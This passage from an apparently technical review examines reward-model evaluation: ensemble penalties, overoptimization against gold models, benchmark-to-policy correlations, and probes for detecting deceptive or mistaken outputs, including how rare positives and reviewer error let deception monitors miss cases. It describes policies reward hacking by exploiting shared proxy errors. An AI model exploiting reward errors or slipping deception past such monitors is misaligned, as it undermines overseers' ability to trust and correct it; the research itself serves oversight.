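A penalty on disagreement can't detect errors that all the models share. If all five models score a response 8, the penalty is zero whether the response deserves an 8 or a 3. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that adding any function with mean zero to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Only information from outside the ensemble can show whether a score is accurate or every model has made the same error.

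Their formulas also show how little extra members help when errors are correlated. If $J$ models each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

$$v=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

When the errors average zero and have thin enough tails, the response chosen from $K$ candidates is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. With $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 candidates, this bound is 3.7 points for one model and 1.7 for the average of five models with uncorrelated errors. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bound is 3.4 for five models and 3.3 for a hundred.

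Penalties have nonetheless worked where ensemble members disagree about the responses that the mean score overrates. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), policies trained on the mean score of a deliberately diverse ensemble overoptimized on a summarization task, and adding a penalty for uncertainty removed the overoptimization. The evidence was again the score of a gold model, which won't fall when the policy exploits an error that the gold model shares with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found the overlong summaries and formulaic layouts by reading the responses.

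### Training a new policy on an old reward

In a simulated control task, a researcher can write the true reward as a formula and needs no gold model. Developers often judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the finished reward could also train new policies from scratch, using simple grid-like and continuous control tasks. Some of the new policies failed, and how badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behavior in its training data.

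The distribution bound suggests one reason. When a reward model and a policy learn together, the comparisons come from behavior that this policy tried, and they correct the reward model's errors as the policy encounters them. A new policy trained with another seed may try behavior that the first one never did. The first policy's success is therefore evidence about the learned reward on the behavior that policy tried during training, but little evidence about it on other behavior.

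Relearning can succeed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a flawed reward using people's preferences, and tests the repaired rewards by training new policies on them. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies were close to optimal. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which keeps it near the conditions in which the reward has already worked.

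### How well a gold model stands in for people

A gold model can score every response, so these experiments measure a proxy's error exactly, without labeler noise. But they measure error against another learned model, which may be easier to imitate than people are. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and all the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model also gives each response a single score, so its preferences never form a cycle or mix two groups of labelers with different tastes. Aouad and colleagues generated their noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula itself. Such experiments can show a proxy failing because it has too little data or too small a network, but they exclude by design the misspecification that repeated human labels can reveal.

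These experiments also omit the gap between labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. A policy trained on human comparisons can exploit both the proxy's errors in predicting labels and the labelers' errors, so overoptimization in practice may well begin earlier than the gold curves suggest.

The gold model also has to judge responses unlike those it was validated on. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48. A small proxy picked an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles from 30,000 candidates, and the gold model gave that answer 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a wrong answer above the right one, though a single prompt doesn't show what happens on average.

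Raychev and colleagues found that their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this isn't evidence of its accuracy on stories from a heavily optimized policy. The gold judge also came from the same model family as the judges it evaluated and, like the ones that did best, gave verdicts without reasoning. When a larger judge from that family compared stories from policies trained by reasoning and non-reasoning judges, it preferred the story from the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases (95% interval 42% to 63%), which is compatible with no advantage. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. Neither a judge nor a person can notice such repetition when reading two stories for one prompt at a time.

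Researchers could check the turning point by asking people to compare the policy's responses when its gold score peaks with its responses from later in training. If people preferred the later responses, the fall in the gold score would reflect the gold model's errors, and stopping training at the peak would give up real improvements.

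## Results on trained policies, live users and new data

Claim 5 is about what happens when people use a reward model or probe. The direct way to test a reward model is to select responses or train a policy with it and measure the quality of the results. Doing this for every candidate is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Several groups have tested this practice by correlating reward models' benchmark accuracy with the quality of the results obtained using them. Accuracy seems to predict quality well for best-of-$n$ selection but much less well for reinforcement learning.

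### Selecting responses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with four responses, only one of them good, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers tested 113 reward models on this benchmark, then used each for best-of-16 selection on seven other tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and similar skills. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each question, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the responses they picked.

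If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is larger because the researchers trained many of them from a few base models and two datasets. All 113 also selected from the same policy's responses, so the result is weaker evidence about other policies. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar result for an older policy, Tulu 2 13B. Reward models that scored higher on its benchmark produced larger gains from best-of-$n$ selection in code and mathematics.

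### Training a policy

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

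Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped in PPO. Their developers had built them on a different model from the policy, or had trained them on prompts unlike those used in PPO. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor choice for training Tulu 3, even though both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues describe the correlation between benchmark scores and the results of reinforcement learning as low, for other benchmarks as well as their own. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

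The plateau may hide differences between reward models, because the researchers reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint. That leaves out any later decline of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. Two reward models with equal peaks could differ in how much the policy worsens if training runs too long.

### Accuracy and the size of the differences

Best-of-$n$ selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences. Suppose a policy gives one of two responses, with probabilities $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and $1-p$. The slope of its expected reward is

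$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2\big]=p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

At $p=0.5$, a reward model with a gap of 1 between the two rewards gives a slope of 0.25, and one with a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both rank the responses correctly, but the second moves the policy a hundred times more slowly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this to real language models. They define the reward variance for a prompt $x$ as

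$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\tfrac12\,E\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount, and the bound grows as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the bound ten times longer.

Doubling every score would quadruple the variance, so the researchers first put all reward models on a common scale. On that scale, a reward model has low variance if most of its range covers differences that rarely appear among the policy's responses. For example, it might separate fluent text from gibberish by several points but give any two fluent answers nearly equal scores. The same reward model would have high variance for a policy that sometimes writes gibberish. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy.

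To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between true rewards without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. They then used each reward model to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

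The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the sixth reward model, which is artificial. Among the other five, the published accuracies and variances have a correlation of 0.999, so those five can't show which of the two mattered. Including the artificial model separates the two and demonstrates that accuracy isn't enough, but not that more accurate reward models are usually worse. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models a study includes.

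The five ordinary reward models are more informative about distribution shift. The one trained without any of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on responses from the original dataset (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The one trained only on the policy's responses ranked last on the original dataset (63.0%) and first on the policy's own (66.0%). A benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore rank these two in the wrong order for training this policy.

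High variance speeds up training but doesn't guarantee a good result. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

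*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse because it counts every departure from the true reward as harmful. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 90% of the time, a fair one 10% of the time and an excellent one almost never. A reward model that overrates fair answers widens the reward gap between the two kinds of answer the policy usually writes, so the policy improves faster at first. Once it writes mostly fair answers, the same error can keep it from learning to write excellent ones.

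### A test with live voters

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested what people think of the trained policies, which a true reward taken from another model can't show. Nine popular reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, the top-scoring response became the preferred one and a response at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs, then put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes over six days.

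The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On this scale, a 44-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated policy 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies had slightly lower ratings than the model they started from, though the differences were smaller than the error bars.

Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena predicted these ratings best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the ratings, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. However, the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship that holds across all reward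 models.

This design, like best-of-$n$ selection, uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. This may be why accuracy did better here than in the reinforcement learning experiments.

The exact correlation of 0.77 deserves little weight. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also report 49 correlations for the human preference data alone, from seven metrics in seven categories of prompt. If 49 independent metrics were all useless, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.72 by chance. The figure is lower for the real metrics because they overlap, and accuracy was the obvious candidate beforehand.

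The predictor and the outcome also came from voters on the same site. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations for the human preference data fell slightly, while those for accuracy on questions with checkable answers stayed the same. Some of the predictive power therefore probably came from both groups of voters liking the same styles.

This table compares the studies, with intervals that treat the reward models as independent.

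| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 selection | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | described as low | – |
| Frick and colleagues | choosing pairs for DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Razin and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 6 | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |

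Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power requires about 29 reward models, so only the first study is large enough. Zang and colleagues' correlation between audit risk and win rate came from ten reward models. The effective number is even smaller when some of the models are related. The nine reward models in the live test came from six families, and the two Athene models ranked first and second.

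The reward models also differ in size, base model and training data, any of which could affect the policy independently of accuracy. A correlation across reward models therefore doesn't establish that making one of them more accurate would improve the policy trained with it.

### Reward-model scores compared with votes

Votes can also check the scores themselves. Chatbot Arena's ratings imply that a language model with a lead of $R$ points wins a fraction

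$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-R/400}}$$

of its comparisons. *CHARM* compares these expected win rates with the ones that reward models imply. At the time, GPT-4o-mini had a rating of 1272 and Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had 1216, so people should have preferred the Gemma model about 42% of the time. According to the scores of one Skywork reward model, it should have won about 79% of the time. For four other reward models, the gap between the two figures was 32, 31, 29 and 9 percentage points.

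The researchers chose this pair because it had the largest gap, so it is a worst case. When the same Skywork model compared GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the gap was less than 5 points. Across language models in general, average reward rose with the Arena rating. The overall correlation can therefore be strong even when the error for one policy is very large.

The Gemma model and the other language models that the reward models overrated had all gone through preference optimization. AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, also overrated the Gemma model. Gemma's win rate there was 72.4%, while GPT-4o's was 57.5%, even though GPT-4o's Arena rating was 69 points higher. The errors seem to be worst for policies already trained on preferences, which is the kind of policy that RLHF produces.

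The 42% comes from votes on Arena users' own prompts, while the reward models scored responses to a different set, so some of the gap could reflect the difference in prompts. The ratings also change over time, but later ones gave 45%, which would hardly alter the result.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *DualEval* by comparing reward models with human votes on the same pairs of responses. They tested a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and a proprietary one that Arena, the company behind the site, had trained on more than five million human comparisons. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice. The 95% intervals in parentheses use the Wilson method and treat the pairs as independent.

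| Domain | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% (67 to 80) | 57.3% (50 to 64) |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% (80 to 92) | 70.8% (62 to 78) |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 71.5% (65 to 77) | 65.5% (59 to 72) |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% (70 to 78) | 59.6% (55 to 64) |

The public reward model scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2, among the highest results that Malik and colleagues list, but its agreement with people about code was barely distinguishable from guessing. A likely reason is that picking one correct answer out of four is a different task from predicting which of two plausible answers a user will like. Disagreement among voters also lowers the best attainable accuracy, but it can't explain most of the shortfall, because Arena's reward model did much better on the same pairs.

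Arena's reward model had an advantage because it was trained on a very large number of human preferences and its developers run the site that supplied the test prompts. Its results may therefore be stronger evidence about claim 1 than about claim 5. The researchers also left out ties, which makes agreement higher than it would be on all pairs.

Agreement of 57% to 71% on single pairs was too low for ranking language models. Li and colleagues ranked 18 models by each reward model's scores in the three specialist domains and compared the results with public leaderboards. The rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.87 for Arena's reward model and 0.25 to 0.54 for the public one. On everyday questions, the correlation between the DualEval rankings from the two reward models was only 0.25.

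### Probes on errors they have not seen

One way to test a probe on a new kind of case is to leave that whole kind out of its training data. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) did this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with probes for arithmetic mistakes. They generated 500 problems of two to four steps and made 1,400 worked versions, 900 of which contain a wrong intermediate result. There are five types of mistake: a result off by one, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large and a percentage of the wrong quantity. The language model reads the earlier steps and has to continue, and a linear probe on its activations predicts whether those steps contain a mistake.

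The best layer's AUROC was above 0.98 in all five model variants tested. The researchers then trained on four types of mistake and tested on the fifth. In a separate check, they held out whole problems so that no near-copy of a test case appeared in training. They report that detection still worked in both checks.

This is better evidence for claim 5 than an ordinary held-out set, but the unseen cases were still similar to the training cases. All the problems come from twelve templates, and a new type of mistake is still a wrong number or unit in the same kind of text. The probes might also detect something simpler than a mistake. With only the last token, their AUROC was exactly 0.5 before the first layer and then rose by about 0.4 in a single layer. One layer is probably not enough to check the arithmetic, but it may be enough to pass along the size of an unusual number. A comparison with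 a network with random weights would help test this.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether the same probes could predict which mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer. Among cases with a mistake in the earlier steps, the AUROC fell to near chance. The probe's score was about as high when the language model recovered from the mistake as when it gave a wrong final answer.

Restricting the test to cases with a mistake affects the AUROC. Suppose half of all cases contain a mistake, and the final answer is wrong in 40% of those and 5% of the rest. A probe that detects mistakes perfectly but can't tell recoverable ones from fatal ones would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting wrong final answers among the cases with mistakes, but about 0.75 among all cases. It would still be somewhat useful for finding answers that need checking.

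Goel and colleagues also used the probes to trigger corrections. Asking the language model to recheck its work or redo the previous step made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. A third method generated several continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four answers and made none wrong. This result is promising but not reliable, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would be corrections about 6% of the time.

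AUROC on new data also doesn't show whether an alarm threshold still works, as the medical probes tested across writing styles demonstrated.

### When positives are rare

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, its AUROC is about 0.998, close to that of the best probe in the arithmetic study. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

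Now suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses there are 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 95. It also raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.0094,$$

or about 0.9%. The correction for a changed share of positives, applied to the probe's probabilities, would give warning of this, but it can't create information that the probe lacks.

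Raising the share of correct alarms to half without catching fewer deceptive responses would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095%. By the rule of three, showing that a probe's rate is that low takes more than 31,000 independent honest responses with no false alarms. In the arithmetic study, the strictest threshold was the 99th percentile of scores on correct work, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 1%.

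### Adding a second check

A developer can send the 10,094 flagged responses to a slower and more accurate check, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation, or a person. A person who spends two minutes on each response would need about 336 hours. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. About 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 46% of the final alarms are correct. The second check runs on only 1% of the traffic, but the two checks together catch 86% of deceptive responses, compared with 95% for the first check alone.

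The second check's error rate has to be measured on responses that the probe flagged, because these are not typical. If the probe reacts to fiction about liars, most of its false alarms will be fiction about liars, and the language model used for the second check may misjudge them too. If the model confirms 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 remain and only 4% of the final alarms are correct.

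No later check can catch a deceptive response that the probe didn't flag, but a developer can lower the probe's threshold so that it misses fewer of them. If the probe then catches 99% of deceptive responses and flags 5% of honest ones, the original second check leaves about 89 real cases and 500 false alarms. The system catches slightly more deceptive responses, but it sends five times as many responses to the second check, and only 15% of its final alarms are correct.

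### Labels after deployment

Once a probe is in use, nobody labels most responses. People review the alarms, so a developer can measure what share of them are correct. The share of deceptive responses that the probe misses is much harder to measure. In the example without a second check, the five missed cases are among 989,906 responses that raised no alarm. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would find no deception 95% of the time. If the probe missed half of all deceptive responses instead of 5%, the reviewer would still find none 60% of the time.

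Reviewing more of the responses that scored just below the threshold makes the estimate more precise if most missed cases have fairly high scores. Weighting each reviewed response by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling. Reviewers would probably still miss a new form of deception that gets low scores.

The reviewers also make mistakes, and when positives are rare, even a low error rate can ruin the estimate. If they recognize all 95 real cases but wrongly confirm 5% of the 9,999 false alarms, they report 595 cases of deception, and the share of correct alarms appears to be 5.9% instead of 0.9%. Deception is especially hard to judge because the text alone may not show whether a false statement was deceptive or an honest error.

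Retraining a probe on reviewed alarms can worsen the selection bias. The old probe caught every deceptive response in the new training data, so the new probe learns more about familiar cases and nothing about the ones the old probe missed. Its accuracy on later reviewed alarms can rise while it keeps missing the same kinds of deception. To avoid this, the developer needs some deceptive responses from a source that doesn't depend on the probe, such as user reports, random audits or deliberate attempts to make the policy deceive.
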